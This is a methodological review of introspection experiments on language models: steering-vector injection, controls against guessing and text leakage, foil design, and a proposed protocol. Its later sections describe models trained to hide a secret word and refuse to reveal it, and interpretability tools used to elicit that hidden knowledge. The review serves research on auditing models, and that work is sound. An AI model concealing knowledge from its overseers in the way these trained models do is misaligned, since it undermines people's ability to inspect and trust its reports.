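If the experimenters had put a love poem in the first message instead of injecting a vector, a model choosing from the list would pick "love" because that was the topic of the conversation, and nobody would call that introspection. A vector added while the model reads a neutral message may work similarly, by leaving a stored record that resembles a conversation about love. This reading fits the finding that the model was at chance when it had to say whether there had been an injection, even with the prompt that yielded the most information about the concept (1.66 bits).

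The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. *Latent Introspection* uses the word for a report that depends on an internal state and that an outsider without special access could not make. The nine-concept test meets this definition because the conversation an outsider sees is the same whichever concept the experimenters inject. Singh and colleagues also require one part of the computation to represent the state of another. They argue that everything a model does uses its internal states, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies a sentence as positive or negative.

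Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring the state as a state. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the rule from real monitoring, so they also want evidence about the model's internal organization.

### What could a stranger have worked out?

A vector also changes what a model writes, and the model can read its own altered text. If its answer to an ordinary question keeps mentioning loaves and bakeries, anyone reading that answer, including the model, could guess "bread" without access to the model's activations. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with outsiders' guesses, and researchers can compare a model's reports with outsiders' guesses in the same way.

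Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, is an example. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence could identify the temperature at least as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which tested whether models judge their own temperature better than that of other models, attributes the models' temperature reports to surface clues in the text.

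A model can sometimes work out the answer from the input alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers did as well as the models or better using only the input, without access to the activations. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the categories behind the labels, so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the most common label.

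### Three baselines for a report

Ferrara combined several of these comparisons in a framework called Open-Weight Masked Introspection. The experimenter alters one part of a model's computation while the model works on a question from an ordinary benchmark. The model then reports whether anything changed, and its report has to beat three baselines.

- **Sham runs** leave the computation alone, which exposes a model that always claims a change.
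- **Impact-matched random vectors** disturb the output as much as the real intervention does. Matching their length isn't enough, because a random direction usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length. The experimenter adjusts the random vector until it changes the next-word probabilities by the same amount.
- **A text-only observer**, an undisturbed copy of the model, sees the visible text and nothing else.

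Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names bread on 40% of trials when the experimenter injects it, on 1% of sham trials and on 3% of trials with random vectors. If the text-only observer names bread on 35% of the injection trials, only 5 of the model's 40 percentage points are beyond what can be inferred from the text. A researcher who had run only the sham trials as a control would have credited the model with 39 points.

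Ferrara's term for the direct steering effect is "first-order leakage". To estimate how much it contributes to detection, the experimenter weakens the intervention step by step and works out the advantage over sham trials, m₀, that would remain as the change in the output approached zero. If the average advantage is m, then:

leakage share = 1 − m₀ / m

If the average advantage is 20 points and 5 remain, the share that disappears is 75%. In the first study, Ferrara varied the strength for only two of the eight models. Ferrara could not calculate the share for those two, partly because their average advantage was 0.14 points, and dividing by a number so close to zero gives a meaningless result.

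The first study did not fully carry out all the controls. The random vectors closely matched the real intervention's impact in one model, overshot it by about 40% in another, and were only set to a standard length in the other six. The observer was also the weakest of the three Ferrara had planned. These gaps would matter more if the models had passed, but their reports were no better than chance even against the sham runs. Several models claimed a change more often after a random vector than after the real intervention. Phi-4, for example, claimed one in 58.0% of its usable reports after a random vector and in 29.5% after the real intervention. The study could not measure whether models name a concept correctly, because its interventions did not add a known one.

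### Pain, bread and the ocean

To test naming, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) injected a pain vector that other researchers had found, along with vectors for sadness and fear, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the other researchers had trained to stop the models from denying feelings. The pain vector strongly affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it never deleted the photographs without an injection, but did so in 80% of trials with the pain vector and 29% with the sadness vector.

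The text-only control has three steps:

1. The model answers a neutral task with the vector on, which may change the answer.
2. It reads the exchange again with the vector on. The vector then goes off, and the model chooses between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.
3. It reads the same exchange, including the altered answer, with no vector at all, and answers the same question.

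The words are identical, so any difference between the two reports comes from the state. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the smaller models never named pain when it was injected. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the injection, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials.

A simple classifier (a linear probe) could distinguish pain from sadness using the activations just before the report, with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when it had only the effects of the altered text. Models that Ferrara trained to report the state named pain on all 40 new tasks.

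This text-only baseline is weak because the text alone led models to name pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials when the question was about the model itself. A model may overlook clues in its own text when asked about its inner state. The reader control therefore has an undisturbed copy judge the altered answer as a passage by someone else. At the highest strength, this reader found pain in 15% to 79% of the answers, depending on the model, which makes it the tougher baseline for any future model that does name its state.

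Lindsey's experiment left the vector on while the model answered, so Ferrara also ran a sustained condition that did the same. In that condition, a report of pain may come directly from the steering. The external-passage control measures this by keeping the same vector on while the model judges the emotional tone of a neutral passage presented as someone else's. If the model finds pain in the passage as often as it reports pain in itself, the vector is biasing its judgements about emotion in general.

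| Condition | Text the model sees | Vector while reading | Vector while reporting | Question is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Its altered answer | On | Off | Itself |
| Text only | Its altered answer | Off | Off | Itself |
| Reader | Its altered answer | Off | Off | The passage |
| Sustained | Its altered answer | On | On | Itself |
| External passage | An unaltered answer | On | On | The passage |

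At about the strength the original study used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of sustained reports. The next table shows how often they named it at two and a half times that strength.

| Model | Sustained | External passage | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 2.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
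| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Llama found pain in other people's neutral passages just as often, so its 37.8% does not by itself show partial success. The comparison has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Many of the reports at this strength were also written in the voice of the injected emotion instead of giving a usable answer, so another model had to classify them.

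Results for sadness and fear were less uniform. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the models named the injected emotion more often in themselves than in the passage. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of judgements about the passage. This could be a sign that the models have some access to their internal states. But the neutral passage also gave them a reason to answer "nothing" that they didn't have when asked about their own feelings, so the vector may just have steered the self-reports more easily.

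Ferrara's results for ordinary topics are the closest to a concept-injection experiment. Llama was given a vector for bread, the ocean or music and had to choose which of two topics matched its state. At the two higher strengths, it chose correctly in 88% to 97% of trials, compared with about 50% for guessing. It also scored 88% to 97% from the text alone, because its altered answers were about the topic.

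Some injected concepts did have an effect that the text doesn't account for. At the highest strength, injecting joy, calm, the ocean or music into Qwen2.5-7B raised the probability of the matching option more than that of any of the ten others in up to 55% of tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance. This seldom changed the answer, and it never happened for bread, pain or sadness. A score that corrects for a model's preference between two options shows a few more small traces of the injected concepts.

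Moving the injection to an earlier layer did change some answers. Llama then chose sadness over fear in 18 more trials per hundred than could be attributed to the text. Ferrara suggests that a vector injected at an early layer may still encode the word it was derived from. If so, this would also be a form of steering.

After being trained to report its state, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named the vectors used in training (pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random vector) on every new task. On vectors it had not trained with, it was right at most 6% of the time, and it called sadness "pain" in every trial. It may have learned to match particular vectors to particular words, so even perfect naming doesn't necessarily come from a general ability to read internal states.

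### Do larger models do better?

Ferrara's two studies cover models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Ferrara notes that larger models, in which other researchers have described introspective reports, still need to be measured. Results on larger models come from studies with less complete controls. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen failed the mismatch test and named concepts less often when the injection at later layers stopped. In the replications of *Latent Introspection* on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, prompts that improved detection did not reliably improve identification (correlations of 0.23 and 0.19, neither significant), whereas the two had risen together in the 32-billion-parameter model.

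For Lindsey's experiment with Claude, an external-passage control matters more than a text-only baseline. The conversation before the answer was fixed and gave no clue to the concept, but the vector stayed on while Claude wrote. One version of the control would ask the steered model what someone else is thinking about and count how often it names the injected concept. In a similar test, Gemma 3 27B was asked for the first word that came to mind, and it gave the injected word far less often than when it was asked about injected thoughts. Outside researchers can't run such a control on the Claude models that Lindsey tested. Singh and colleagues point out that they couldn't repeat the original experiment either, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access.

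## Which experimental designs keep guessing from passing as access?

An experimenter can make a lucky guess less likely to pass as access by choosing the list of concepts, the answer options, or the kind of answer the model has to give. Some designs avoid the problem by not asking the model to name a concept, but they provide no evidence that it can identify the concept.

### Choosing the concepts

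If every concept on the list is a common, concrete, typical noun, the results can't show whether a model does as well on words it would rarely guess. Researchers can use word norms to stratify the list, dividing the candidate words into groups and drawing the same number from each. Three bands of frequency (Zipf values below 3, from 3 to 4, and above 4), two of concreteness (below 2.5 and above 4) and two of typicality give 12 groups, so 20 words from each make a list of 240. Leaving out the middle of the concreteness scale also avoids many of the words on which raters disagreed.

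A model that only guesses common, concrete words will almost never name rare, abstract ones, so correct answers on those words are harder to dismiss as guesses. Success on only common, concrete words is less informative, because a model may also do badly on rare words if their vectors carry a weaker signal.

Experimenters should make all their vectors in the same way. Hahami, Jain and Sinha used two methods in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). For five concepts, including dust and trumpets, they subtracted the activations for other words. For another five, including betrayal and recursion, they compared 20 sentences expressing the concept with 20 expressing a contrasting one. Any difference in accuracy between the two groups could therefore come from the method rather than the concepts. The choice of words in the subtracted average matters too. Lindsey used mostly concrete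 words, which may have favoured abstract nouns. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* instead subtracts an average over the English words in the model's vocabulary.

It is also best to settle the list of concepts before finding out which ones work. For its task of locating an injection, *A mechanistic study* tried nearly every English word in each model's vocabulary, kept the best 3,000, tested those more thoroughly and kept the best 300. The final accuracy came from new trials with different text, so lucky results during selection did not inflate it much. But it applies to concepts the experimenters chose because the model could locate them, and an ordinary word would probably do worse.

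### Foils as tempting as the target

In a forced choice, the model picks the injected concept from a list that also contains wrong options, or foils. As in Wheeler's test with letters, the design has to stop a preference for one option from raising the score. None of the reports of the injection experiments discussed here describes matching foils on word norms, but the procedure is simple. Suppose an experimenter needs three foils for "trumpet". The values in this table are invented.

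| Candidate | Zipf value | Concreteness | People who name it first in its category | Share of the model's forced guesses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trumpet | 3.6 | 4.9 | 3% | 0.2% | Target |
| Kettle | 3.5 | 4.9 | 4% | 0.3% | Keep |
| Ladder | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3% | 0.2% | Keep |
| Helmet | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2% | 0.2% | Keep |
| Lantern | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3% | 6.0% | Reject: the model guesses it too often |
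| Guitar | 4.2 | 4.9 | 35% | 0.9% | Reject: too common and typical |
| Apple | 4.4 | 5.0 | 40% | 50.0% | Reject: too common, typical and often guessed |

The three foils are within 0.2 Zipf points of "trumpet", so none is more than 1.6 times as common or as rare. "Lantern" matches "trumpet" on every norm, but this model says "lantern" 30 times as often as "trumpet" when it has to guess. An experimenter can use norms to make a shortlist, but still has to check it against the model's own guesses, preferably those made under random vectors.

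The experimenter then injects each of the four words equally often and offers the same four options every time, in a new order. If "trumpet" were always the target, a model that chose it 40% of the time without any information would score 40%.

Rotating the target like this keeps a pure guesser at 25% even if the foils are badly matched. Matching still matters because a strong favourite can hide real information. Suppose that injecting a word makes it three times as strong an answer. If the four options are equally strong before the injection, the model chooses correctly half the time (3 out of 6). If one option is instead a favourite 100 times as strong as each of the others, the model is right 99% of the time when the favourite is injected but only 3% of the time for the other three words. Its average is 27%, barely above chance, even though each injection still triples the word's strength.

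Foils can also be close to the target in meaning. For multiple-choice questions in *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) wrote 116 sets of three, each containing a specific concept, its general kind and a sibling, such as a golden retriever, a dog and a poodle. A model that detects only "some sort of dog" can rule out an unrelated foil such as a trumpet but has to guess between the retriever and the poodle. Unrelated foils therefore test whether the model has any information about the concept, and sibling foils test whether it has identified the exact one. The general option needs care because a guesser may prefer "dog", which is much more common than "golden retriever".

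### Did naming collapse under multiple choice?

Hahami and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B could name injected concepts when it answered freely, with a best result of 20% using Lindsey's prompt. They conclude that it can't identify the concept in a multiple-choice test, where its best results were about 60% with two options (50% by chance) and about 20% with ten (10% by chance). Their summary table gives slightly lower figures, 55.6% and 18.2%.

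The experiment is too small to establish either the success or the collapse. A model that identified the concept on 20% of trials, the rate for free answers, and guessed evenly on the rest would score 60% with two options and 28% with ten. The two-option result is about what this would produce. The ten-option result is lower, but by only about two trials, since each combination of layer, strength and vector type had about 20. The 60% is not evidence that the model identified the concept, because random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time, and this was the best of 24 combinations. The 20% for free answers rests on about four correct names.

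The averages over all settings are stranger. Llama scored 24.2% with two options and 2.3% with ten, far below what guessing should produce. Three features of the test could have lowered its scores:

- **The foils never changed roles.** They came from a fixed set of nine words, including "Apple", "Beach" and "Laughter", which the experimenters never injected. The ten-option list always contained all nine, so a model that always chose "Apple" would score zero.
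- **The grading may have rejected correct letters.** The prompt demanded a single letter, but an answer also had to pass a second check on whether it coherently described the model's thoughts or mental states. A bare "C" hardly does that.
- **This model may be bad at answering with letters.** Ferrara tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to report injected states by letter from a shuffled list. In two attempts it was right on only 5% and 12.5% of trials with nothing injected. When Ferrara trained it to answer with the option's name, it reported all six training states correctly on new tasks.

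Letter answers have an advantage, since injecting a bread vector shouldn't particularly favour "C". If steering alone produced Llama's correct free answers, it should name the concept correctly far less often when it answers with letters. To check that the format isn't causing the drop, an experimenter can put the concept in the text, inject nothing, and see whether the model picks the matching letter. Lists can work for larger models, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen in *Latent Introspection*.

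### Correcting for a favourite option

When a model chooses between only two options, its choice may hide a change in their probabilities. Suppose that without an injection, the model gives "fear" a probability of 80% and "anger" 20%. Injecting the anger vector raises "anger" to 35%, but the model still chooses "fear", so a count of correct choices shows no effect.

Ferrara's margin score addresses this. The margin is the logarithm of the target's probability minus that of the other option:

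margin = ln P(anger) − ln P(fear)

In the example, the margin rises from −1.39 to −0.62, so the trial counts in favour of anger. The score is the share of trials in which the injection raises the margin. A fixed preference for "fear" affects the margin equally with and without the injection, so it cancels out.

The margin score showed small effects that did not appear in the models' choices. Across nine kinds of injected state, three strengths and three versions of the models, the score was reliably higher with the vector than with the altered text alone in 13 of 81 comparisons, while chance would produce about two. The choices moved reliably towards the injected state in 6 of 162 comparisons and away from it in 20.

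The two measures can move in opposite directions. At the highest strength, the anger vector moved Qwen2.5-7B's margin towards "anger" in 97% of trials, compared with 68% for the text alone. But the model chose "anger" over "fear" in 48% of trials with the vector, compared with 59% with the text alone. The margin score counts how often the margin rises, not by how much. The vector probably produced many small increases, and the text fewer but larger ones, which changed the choice more often. Reporting the average change in the margin as well would show whether this is the case.

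The correction also assumes that an injection does not weaken preferences in general. If any disturbance pushed the model towards an even choice, the margin for "anger" would rise whatever the experimenter injected, because it started below zero. Injecting a random vector can reveal this problem. Another solution is to inject each emotion on separate trials and subtract one margin from the other. If the margin for "anger" is −0.62 after both the anger vector and the fear vector, the difference is zero and the answers contain no information about which emotion was present. All these calculations need the model's answer probabilities, so outside researchers can't use them on models that provide only text.

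### Asking how strong or where

A model's preference for the word "bread" has no effect on its answers to questions about an injection's strength or position. But models can also prefer certain numbers, labels and positions, so these questions need their own controls.

Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify injections as weak (strength 1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 or more). They report up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, and consider this their most surprising finding. But the 70% comes from a setting in which the strength was always 9, so a model that always answered "moderate" would score 100% without detecting the injection. The full experiment used strengths of 4, 9 and 16, and the same model would be right on a third of all trials. Llama was right on 18.3%. It did not always answer "moderate", since the paper quotes a correct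 answer of "very strong", but the 70% is not evidence that it could tell the strengths apart. To show that, an experimenter would have to report how often it gave each answer at each strength.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a better version. The experimenter injects the same concept into two sentences, at strength 7 in one and 3 in the other, and asks the model which has the stronger injected thought. The experimenter then swaps the strengths and repeats the question. A model that always answers "1" scores 50%. A general shift towards "yes" does not help either, because neither answer is "yes". Such shifts can be large. When *Latent Introspection* gave Llama 3.3 70B a document on how models might introspect, the model reported an injection in 97% of trials without one.

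The ten-position task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, where the model answers with a position's label or "none", also needed controls. With nothing injected, the experimenters wrote the start of the answer ("It is located in TOKEN") and recorded which position the model favoured. They then removed words that drew too many of these guesses and grouped the rest so that the ten words in each list drew about the same number. They also shuffled the labels, so the third word might be labelled 8. This table shows the results for digits.

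| Model | Correct position, digits in order | Correct position, digits shuffled | Correct "none", digits in order | Correct "none", digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 44.5% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 35.7% | 70.0% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 62.4% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

With shuffled digits, Llama reported a position in 26 of the 30 trials with no injection. Its 35.7% accuracy is still well above what those guesses would produce, since each position was the target equally often, so a fixed preference can average no more than 10%. Shuffling lowered accuracy in all three models, most in Llama. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of matching labels to positions.

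In another control, the experimenters replaced a word in the list with either the concept word or a random word, and injected nothing. The models pointed to the replaced word in 1% to 11% of trials, so an out-of-place word in the text does not produce the same answers as an injection.

With random vectors of the same relative size, Qwen reported the correct position in 0.8% of trials, Llama in 6.7% and Gemma in none. The paper concludes that the models respond to what was injected and not just to a disturbance. But the comparison favours concepts, because the experimenters chose the 300 best from a whole vocabulary and did not select the random vectors. A fairer test would use unselected concepts, or choose the best random vectors in the same way. The random vectors also seem to have had some effect. Llama reported a position in 24.9% of its random-vector trials, and about 27% of those reports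 were correct, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

A model could identify the position of every injection without being able to tell bread from dust. One way to test whether it can tell them apart is to inject "bread" at one position and "dust" at another, then ask where "bread" is. The question already contains the word, so the model gets no credit for being inclined to say it, and the experimenter can rotate the positions. The model might still solve the task much as it finds a word in a text, by matching "bread" in the question to a bread-like pattern at one position. It would then be using information about the concept, but critics would probably not call that introspection.

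### Labels without a meaning

Word preferences also become irrelevant if the answers are arbitrary labels. Singh and colleagues used such labels when they re-examined whether a model can predict labels calculated from its activations on example sentences. The sentences describe actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". In the original experiment, researchers trained a simple classifier to find the direction in the activations that separates acceptable actions from unethical ones. They then labeled each sentence by which side of that direction it fell on.

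A model can do this task by judging the actions, without access to the direction. Shuffling the ethical categories before training the classifier removes this shortcut. Training still produces a definite direction in the activations. A model that could monitor its position along it should still predict the labels, but accuracy fell sharply in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

Labels that do have a meaning are often predictable from simple clues. In a related experiment, models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a fact they had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. Gemma 3 27B's predictions about the learned fact were right 48% of the time. A classifier given only the model's initial representations of "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, was right 57% of the time.

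The fall in accuracy after relabelling shows that the original scores were not good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that the models lack access. Later computations may not use an arbitrary direction, and the direction may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that monitors other aspects of its state. Relabelling also makes the rule much harder to guess, but it doesn't remove all the information from the text, since the activations are calculated from that text.

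An injection experiment could borrow the idea by labelling bread injections "X" and dust injections "Y" in the examples and asking for the label of a new injection. Success would show that the model can distinguish the two states, whatever words it prefers. Like designs that ask about strength and position, this one removes the bias towards certain words, but it doesn't test whether the model can identify the injected concept as bread or dust.

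In their other control, Singh and colleagues tested whether a model confuses an injection with a strange prompt. They used the prompt to describe the model as obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. They also varied the order of the answer options, because the models were sensitive to it.

This control mainly tests detection, because the prompt names the concept and any reader could repeat it. It tests content if the experimenter puts one concept in the prompt and injects another. The model will name the concept in the prompt if it relies on the text, and should name the injected one if it uses the injection.

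### Models trained to name concepts

If a model fails one of these tests, it may lack the ability, or the test may be too hard or badly scored. A positive control, a model known to have the ability, helps tell these explanations apart. Fonseca Rivera and Africa created such models by training seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name an injected concept. In the others, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one, the vector was random, or there was no injection.

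They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training set. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of injections. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest detection rate, at 95.5%, and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Naming rates ranged from 29.1% in Llama 3 8B to 78.2% in Gemma 2 9B. The grader accepted near misses such as "affection" for "love", but guesses would still rarely be right on such a varied list.

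The list was stratified by type of concept, though not by published norms. The table shows Gemma's results at one injection strength.

| Type of concept | Number | Examples | Detected | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday things | 10 | Violin, sandwich | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Abstract ideas | 15 | Entropy, mercy | 93.3% | 78.3% |
| Verbs and adjectives | 15 | Running, fragile | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Technical and specialist language | 16 | SQL queries, chess notation | 93.8% | 81.3% |
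| Words in other languages | 65 | German, Japanese and Swahili words | 91.5% | 76.9% |

A model that guessed concrete words would do much worse on abstract concepts than on concrete ones. Gemma did only 6.7 percentage points worse, or one of the 15 abstract concepts, so a preference for concrete words can explain little of its success.

The trained Gemma also correctly named the injected concept in 89% of trials when the prompt asked about a different one. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the system instructions set a different topic, but there were no recorded cases of it naming that topic instead. It correctly rejected random vectors in 94% of trials. The injected vector acted only on the last token of the prompt, so it did not directly affect each word of the answer, though its stored effects could still have steered the model.

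These results show that a model can learn to name concepts it has not trained on, and that an open naming test can detect this. The training may have created this ability, so the results do not show that ordinary models have it. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%.

How far the ability extends seems to depend on the training. Ferrara's models, trained on six states, rarely named new ones when asked with the training prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained on 500 concepts, which may be why their models did much better on new ones. Their Gemma model still detected almost no vectors from methods that produced directions very different from those of the training vectors. A positive control should therefore use the same kind of vector, prompt and answer format as the main experiment.

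### A protocol

This protocol combines the designs above and does not come from any one paper. The numbers are suggestions for an open model whose activations and answer probabilities are available.

1. **Choose the words.** Draw 240 words, 20 from each of the 12 groups defined by frequency, concreteness and typicality. Make every vector in the same way, and do not drop concepts that fail.
2. **Measure the guesses.** Force the model to name a concept under several thousand random vectors, using the same prompt as in the main experiment. Forced identification, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, works here.
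3. **Build the sets.** Within each group, form five sets of four words that are unrelated in meaning and that the model guesses about equally often. Add some sets of siblings to test for the exact concept.
4. **Check the format.** Put a concept in the text, inject nothing, and make sure the model can choose the matching number from a shuffled list. If it can't, score the probabilities of the words instead and treat steering as a possible explanation.
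5. **Choose the settings.** Pick the layer, strength and prompt on a separate set of words, then leave them unchanged.
6. **Run the forced choice.** Inject each of the 240 words with its own set as the options. Stop the injection before the question, so that the vector can't act on the answer directly.
7. **Run the controls.** Repeat the trials with no injection, with random vectors, and with one word in the prompt and another injected. If the model writes anything before the question, give the same text to an undisturbed copy.
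8. **Ask for free answers.** On separate trials, force the model to name the concept without a list, and keep every name it gives. Fit the choice model to estimate how much the norms, related meanings and the exact concept each contribute.
9. **Train a positive control.** Teach a copy of the model to name other concepts, and give it the same test. If the copy fails too, a failure by the original model says little.

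With one trial per word, a guesser would score 25% in step 6, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a score of 33% would be hard to attribute to luck. For a single group of 20 words, the standard error is nearly ten points, too large for comparing such groups. Comparing all 120 concrete words with all 120 abstract ones is more realistic, but only a difference of about 11 points or more would stand out from chance. Repeating the trials with new orders of the options makes each word's score more precise, but testing whether the result holds for words in general requires more words.

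## Does the same problem arise when the concept is hidden rather than injected?

Researchers also ask about concepts that were not injected with a steering vector, such as a secret word, a fact about a person, or a word that fits a definition. In these cases, no vector can push the model under study towards the answer, but guessing is still possible, and the text that the model has read or written can make a guess much better than a blind one.

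### Twenty secret words

In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play it, each with its own secret word from a list of 1,000 common English nouns. The training conversations contain hints but never the word itself, so each model has to infer its word from the hints.

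The paper reports no guessing prior, but its list of secrets limits how well a model can score by guessing. Each secret gets the same number of trials, so by the expected-hit formula, a guesser with no information can average at most 1 in 20, or 5%. The score from guessing typical words depends on whether those words are on the list. Llama 3.1 405B, which tends to answer "Name a word" with "cloud", would score 5% by repeating that word, because "cloud" is one of the secrets. Qwen3-235B would score 0% by repeating "apple", which is not on the list. Guessing evenly among the 1,000 nouns would score 0.1%.

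The last column of the table applies the earlier correction for guessing, using the most that a blind guess could score.

| Method | Correct | Most a blind guess could score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the secret | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Write "My secret word is" and let the model continue | 2.0% | 5% | 0% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 57.5% | 5% | 55.3% |
| Let another model guess from one reply | 54.5% | 5% | 52.1% |
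| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 5% | 12.1% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35.0% | 25% | 13.3% |

The 2.0% is four correct answers in 200, which guessing a few common nouns could produce by luck. The logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into word scores, does better than any blind guess. But those activations come from a reply full of hints, and in this test another model given only such a reply names the secret more than three times as often.

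In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used three secrets: gold, moon and flag. With so few, always guessing "moon" scores 33%, so they measured improvement. A small "auditor" model guessed the secret from a prompt and a reply, then guessed again with clues taken from the activations. Any bias the auditor had toward "moon" affected both scores. The clues generally helped when they came from a model with a secret. Clues taken in the same way from the original Gemma did not help with the Taboo words, so the benefit came from the secret and not from having a few more words to choose from.

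When the prompt demanded the secret and the Taboo model refused, its reply contained no hints, and almost every method failed. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used prompts of this kind to test a different tool, the activation oracle, which is a copy of a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Across 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Correcting for a 5% guessing rate leaves about 17% for the oracle and nothing for the earlier method.

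*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports 46.6% accuracy on a secret-word task. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. This filter works because the oracle's wrong answers vary. If an oracle said "apple" whenever it had no information, its answers in those cases would all agree, and someone who didn't already know the secret words could mistake that agreement for confidence.

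Giving the same text to models with different secrets is a more direct way to rule out guessing. If an answer were just a favourite word or a word suggested by the text, it would be the same for every model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a comparison, using a tool that describes activations in words. Three Taboo models made from the same base model received identical text, and the tool gave a different answer for each.

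*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It groups a Taboo model's activations into regions and keeps only those that the original Gemma's activations never enter when it reads the same transcripts. This should discard most of what the hints alone would evoke. In 12 of 21 models, the secret was the closest word in the whole vocabulary to at least one remaining region, and in 17 it was among the closest four. The method gets several guesses when a model has several remaining regions, but even dozens of random guesses from the whole vocabulary would rarely include the secret.

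Training can also make a word less likely than it would be in an ordinary guess. Cywiński and colleagues found that their training strongly suppresses the English secret word, and that asking for it in another language works better. The suppression can carry over to an oracle, since an oracle trained on top of a Taboo model rarely recovers that model's secret, according to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In such cases, failure to name the word is weak evidence that the activations lack it.

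### Do descriptions of activations beat the text?

The activations are supposed to determine an oracle's answer, so an effect like steering is not a flaw here. But activations also encode the text that produced them, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion. An oracle can also ignore the activations and answer from what it learned in its own training.

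Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that neither of two activation decoders outperformed a model that saw only the text. One decoder was trained to answer questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into an ordinary model without that training. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained decoder averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. With a Mistral model, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%.

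They then needed facts that the text does not reveal, so they invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. The decoder received activations from a prompt about a person and had to give, for example, the person's country or favourite food. One version used attributes that suited the names, another shuffled those attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. This table averages their results over six attributes.

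| Facts | Who knows them | Text only | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit the names | Target | 15.2% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Shuffled | Target | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Made up | Target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Made up, with at most ten answers per attribute | Target and decoder | | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| Made up, with at most ten answers per attribute | Decoder only | | 27.0% | 37.2% |

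The guessing prior here is a stereotype, in which a name suggests a country and the country suggests a food. Shuffling the facts breaks those links and removes most of the trained decoder's score. When the decoders were given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the model had learned. The 11.8% for Patchscopes comes mostly from sports and board games. Patchscopes produces one answer per layer and gets credit if any of them is right, which helps when there are few possible answers.

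The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the decoders. A faithful decoder should score zero when the target model lacks all of the facts, but both decoders did about as well as when the model contained them.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own test with shuffled facts. Accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained models to about 14% for open-model oracles, and an oracle made from Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The nine-point gain suggests that the open-model oracles read something, but training may also have changed how they guess, which the untrained models' 5% can't show. Scoring an oracle's answers against the facts of other people on the list would measure its own prior. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when confidence is low.

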